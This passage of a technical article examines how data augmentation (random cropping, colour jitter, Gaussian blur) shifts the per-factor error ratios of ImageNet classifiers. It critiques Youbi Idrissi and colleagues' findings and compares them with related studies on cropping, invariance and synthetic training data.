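| ImageNet-X | An annotator compares it with three prototypes | Texture, subcategory, object blocking | Little |
| Labels by Hoiem and colleagues | An annotator describes the object | Size | Two older kinds of detector only |
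| Robot recordings | A person moves the object | Distance from the camera | Two convolutional networks behaved alike |
| ObjectNet | Photographers follow random instructions | The 40–45% drop combines all three controls | Older than vision transformers |
| OOD-CV | A web search, then selection by people | Weather, shape, pose | ResNet-50 and Swin-T lose about the same |
| OOD-CV-v2 | The same, plus pasted objects for occlusion | Occlusion, context, texture | ResNet-50 and Swin-T lose about the same |
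| COVAR | Software edits an ImageNet photograph | Viewpoint, size | Only CLIP and SigLIP models, with the same two hardest changes |

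## What changes in training do to the error profile

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested the effect of a single training choice by training the network ResNet-50 many times and changing only the strength of one data augmentation, a random alteration of the training pictures.

### One network, retrained many times

Every run used stochastic gradient descent, 512 pictures per training step and 80 passes through the training set, with the pictures in the same order. Only the augmentation strength and the random seed varied. The researchers trained several networks at each strength and reported the statistically significant effects on the error ratios.

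Random cropping cuts a rectangle from a random place in the picture and enlarges it to the network's input size. In the experiment, the smallest area allowed was lowered from 100% of the picture, which means no cropping, to the usual default of 8%.

At full strength, colour jitter changed 80% of the pictures, altering brightness and contrast by up to 40% and saturation and hue by up to 10%. It also turned half of the pictures grey and solarised 30%, inverting their bright pixels.

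Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The strongest blur had a standard deviation of 3.6 pixels, more than even self-supervised training normally uses.

The numbers in the table are the outermost marks on the scale of each plot, so they only approximate how far a ratio moved.

| Augmentation | Error ratios that fell as it got stronger | Error ratios that rose |
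|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | Pose (0.775 to 0.70), pattern (0.95 to 0.85), partial view (1.4 to 1.0) | Subcategory (1.8 to 2.0), background (1.025 to 1.10), smaller (1.4 to 1.6) |
| Colour jitter | Colour (1.15 to 1.10), darker (1.6 to 1.2), larger (1.4 to 1.2) | Background (1.04 to 1.06), smaller (1.40 to 1.55), pose (0.78 to 0.82) |
| Gaussian blur | Subcategory (1.75 to 1.0), colour (1.1 to 1.0), texture (2.0 to 1.0) | Brighter (0.8 to 1.2), background (1.02 to 1.04), pose (0.8 to 1.0) |

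The text states the direction of change for most of these factors. The directions for "background" and "smaller" under jitter, and for "brighter" and "background" under blur, are inferred from the plots, where each row seems to show three factors that improved followed by three that got worse.

The caption contradicts itself about whether cropping makes the network more or less robust to background. It first lists background as a factor on which cropping makes the network less robust, then states that the cropped models "become robust towards background and texture". The layout of the plots supports the first statement. "Robust" is probably a mistake for "biased", because Hermann and colleagues had found that smaller minimum crops make a network rely more on texture, as noted in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024).

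### How much of the side effects is arithmetic

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that the benefits of augmentation are "always accompanied by detrimental impacts on unexpected factors". But the top-factor ratios always average 1, so when some fall, others must rise. Finding side effects is therefore uninformative, though their size may be useful to know.

The three factors whose ratios fell with cropping together account for about 39.5% of the network's errors without cropping and 35.2% with the strongest cropping. The combined share of all the other factors therefore rises from 60.5% to 64.8%, a relative increase of about 7%. If cropping did not change the relative difficulty of the other factors, each of their ratios would rise by 7%. The same calculation for jitter gives a rise of only 1%, because two of the three factors that improved are rare. The table compares these expected ratios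 with the plotted ones.

| Augmentation | Factor | Ratio without it | Ratio at full strength | Ratio expected from arithmetic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Background | 1.025 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cropping | Smaller | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.50 |
| Cropping | Subcategory | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.93 |
| Jitter | Background | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Jitter | Smaller | 1.40 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Jitter | Pose | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

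Arithmetic accounts for the whole effect of cropping on background, about two-thirds of its effect on subcategory and half of its effect on smaller objects. It explains very little of the rises in pose and smaller objects under jitter. Some factor outside the plots must have improved to balance those rises, most likely pattern, the only common factor missing from that row.

The rise in the pose ratio under jitter, a side effect that the paper's abstract calls surprising, is small. If the network's overall error rate stayed at 24%, its error rate on pose photographs would go from 18.7% to 19.7%, or about 145 more mistakes on 15,031 photographs. If jitter instead lowered the overall error rate to 22.8%, a pose ratio of 0.82 would mean an error rate of 18.7% on pose photographs, the same as before, so jitter would have reduced errors on other photographs without adding any on pose photographs.

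The factor accuracies would settle this, but the figure shows only ratios. For pose, we would need only the overall accuracy and the accuracy on pose, each with and without jitter. The package from Youbi Idrissi and colleagues can calculate them from the runs' saved predictions.

Some of the benefits also come from very few photographs. At an overall error rate of 24%, the drop in errors for darker pictures under jitter is about 12 of 123 photographs, and the drop for larger objects is about 7 of 151. Several runs at each strength show that a difference isn't due to the random seed, but every run is tested on the same 151 photographs, so the runs don't show whether the difference would hold on others.

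### Blur and the loss of accuracy

Blur has the largest effects. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that it makes the network more robust to unusual textures by removing most of the texture from the training pictures, which forces the network to use other features.

When networks were trained on blurred pictures, the high ratios for texture and subcategory fell towards 1 and the low ratio for pose rose towards it. A general loss of accuracy would look much the same, because a network's ratios have less room to differ from 1 as its error rate grows. Such a loss is possible because a network trained on heavily blurred pictures may do badly on sharp test photographs.

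Suppose the network trained without blur gets 24% of all photographs and 48% of the texture photographs wrong, a ratio of 2.0, while a network trained with strong blur gets 50% and 65% wrong, a ratio of 1.3. Judged by this ratio, the second network would look more robust to texture even though it fails on more texture photographs. Overall accuracy at each blur strength would show whether this happened.

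Blur is also an imprecise way to remove texture, since it softens an object's outline as well. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) removed texture from test pictures with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and disrupted local shape by shuffling patches. In 88.0% of the 1,000 classes, networks depended more on local shape than on texture. The exceptions included stingrays, bath towels and Chesapeake Bay retrievers. If networks already depend more on local shape for most classes, a training method that discourages the use of texture has less to change. The 88.0% figure depends on the strength of each alteration, though, because a weaker shuffle would make local shape look less important.

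### Why cropping may hurt smaller objects

In the abstract on the preprint's web page, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues report a different side effect, that strong cropping hurts robustness on smaller objects. Arithmetic accounts for only about half of that rise, and cropping could plausibly explain the rest. A crop that covers a quarter of a photograph will often miss a small object. The picture keeps its label, so the network learns to connect the label with whatever surrounds the object. A crop that does contain the object enlarges it, so the network sees few small objects in training.

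A random crop both moves and enlarges the object. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with each effect alone.

| Training augmentation | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (fixed central crop) | 63.49% |
| Central crop of random size (enlarges only) | 67.84% |
| Shift by up to 30% (moves only) | 69.14% |
| Shift and central crop of random size | 69.30% |
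| Standard random crop | 70.05% |

Shifting the picture gave 5.65 of the 6.56 points of average accuracy that standard cropping adds. An engineer whose objects are often small could therefore try shifting alone, which avoids the enlargement and gives up less than a point. Another option is to keep random crops but choose mild ones more often. One version of this reached 70.17% accuracy, compared with 70.11% for evenly spread crop sizes. Bouchacourt and colleagues did not have factor labels, so someone would still have to measure how accurate these recipes are on smaller objects.

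### Tailoring augmentation to classes

If an augmentation helps with some factors and hurts with others, an engineer could apply it only to the classes that need it. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried this with colour jitter, which improves the darker, colour and larger factors. They selected the class groups with a "prevalence shift" above 1.0 for any of these factors, 402 classes in total, and added jitter to the usual cropping only for those classes.

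They plotted the resulting error ratios next to those of three recipes applied to every class (cropping only, jitter only, and both), but they don't state whether tailoring helped. The plot can't show whether it did, because it gives ratios without accuracies.

It is also unclear how classes were selected for jitter. Elsewhere in the same appendix, "shift" means the error ratio minus 1, so a shift above 1.0 would be an error ratio above 2. If "shift" means the ratio itself here, the threshold only requires a factor to be harder than average. The 123 photographs for the "darker" factor average about seven per class group, so one or two mistakes could decide whether dozens of classes received jitter.

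For each class, Bouchacourt and colleagues looked for the alteration that made pairs of pictures of that class most similar in the network's internal representation. The best alteration for each class raised similarity by an average of 3.36%, while the best single alteration for all classes raised it by about 0.02%. This gave them reason to expect that tailoring augmentations to each class would help, but training that way brought no significant gain in accuracy on ImageNet.

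Kirichenko and colleagues offer an explanation for such failures in their study of classes that get worse when cropping gets stronger. Some crops of a car show little more than a wheel but are still labeled "car". The network then answers "car" for photographs of the class "wheel", and accuracy on wheels drops. To fix this, the engineer has to crop the cars less, even though the affected class is wheels.

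Balestriero and colleagues removed cropping from the classes that it hurt, and accuracy on those classes fell further. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder cropping on the classes with the largest increase in false positives.

| Recipe for ResNet-50 | All classes | The 50 classes hurt most by cropping | The other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cropping for every class (8%) | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
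| Mild cropping for every class (60%) | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| No random cropping for classes that it hurts | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Milder cropping for 50 classes that attract wrong answers | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

Their recipe raised accuracy by 2.4 points on the 50 classes and lowered it by 0.1 overall. They chose the classes to change by counting mistakes on the validation photographs and measured accuracy on the same photographs, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

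The same mechanism could affect the 402 classes. Extra jitter for one class can make its training images look like those of another, and errors then appear in a class whose augmentation didn't change. An analyst who tailors augmentation to factors should also check the classes whose augmentation stayed the same.

Part of the harm to classes also comes from the labels. Under strong cropping, the 50 classes lost about 5 points of accuracy on the original labels but only about 1 on the ReaL labels. For barn spiders, strong cropping lowered accuracy from 63% to 47% on the original labels but gave the best result on the ReaL labels. About 53% of the confusions in the worst-hit classes were between closely related classes, such as frying pans and woks, and 16% were between practically identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The labels may also explain cropping's effect on the subcategory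 factor, since annotators marked that factor for unusual types within a class. Recomputing the cropping results with the ReaL labels would test this.

### Data or architecture

Bouchacourt and colleagues give some support to the advice from Youbi Idrissi and colleagues to favour data and augmentation over architecture. They measured invariance, meaning how little a network's internal description of a picture changes when someone alters the picture:

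invariance = (b − d) / b

Here d is the distance between the network's descriptions of a picture and its altered copy, and b is the distance between its descriptions of two unrelated pictures. A value of 1 means the alteration does not change the description, and 0 means it changes the description as much as swapping in an unrelated picture would.

One study compared a ResNet-18 and a large vision transformer before and after training. Training made both networks more invariant to shifts and changes of colour, whereas architecture mattered little. The transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts than the ResNet, even before training, although convolution is supposed to help a network cope with shifted objects. Augmentation added a little invariance to shifts and hardly any to size. The researchers conclude that invariance comes mainly from the data.

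The two studies aren't independent, because Bouchacourt and Ibrahim worked on both. Every trained network in the invariance study learned from ImageNet, so the comparison shows that training on ImageNet increases invariance, but not that training on a more varied collection would increase it further. A network can also represent an object stably and still misclassify it.

Training made the networks less invariant to rotation and shear, which rarely account for differences between ImageNet pictures of the same class. Networks seem to become invariant to the variation in their training pictures. If so, a larger collection with the same mix of pictures would leave rare factors about as rare, which may be why models trained on more data have nearly the same error profile as the rest. Deliberately adding pictures of partly hidden objects or unusual textures might help, but neither study tested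 this.

Augmentation can crop, recolour or blur a photograph, but it can't show the back of a television or a sheared sheep, so it is a limited substitute for photographs that do.

### Choosing training pictures by factor

The 12,000 labelled training photographs include too few examples of the factors on which the network fails to give it extra training on them. Only 5 have multiple objects as their top factor, 4 have brighter, 16 have person blocking and 17 have object blocking. A network shown the same 17 photographs repeatedly would probably memorise them. Even when the labels include every factor present in a photograph, only 69 photographs have object blocking.

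At that rate, ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs should include about 1,700 with object blocking as the top factor and 9,300 with texture. To find them, someone would have to label about a hundred times as many photographs as before, or have a vision-language model label them and check its labels against people's.

*SafeFix* (2025) uses an image generator to make pictures with the rare attributes that a model fails on, checks them and adds them to the training set. One of its tests covers failures related to attributes such as texture and colour in ten ImageNet classes. *HiBug2*, a related method, retrieves suitable pictures from the web.

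*Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) describes a method that doesn't depend on factors. It generates new versions only of the training pictures that a network is slow to learn. On ImageNet, generating new versions of 65% of the pictures this way gave a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 higher accuracy than a method that generated a new version of every picture.

The main ImageNet results for both methods are accuracies over whole validation sets, which can't show how performance on untargeted factors changed. Improvement on a rare factor such as texture would also barely raise these accuracies, because so few of the validation photographs have that factor.
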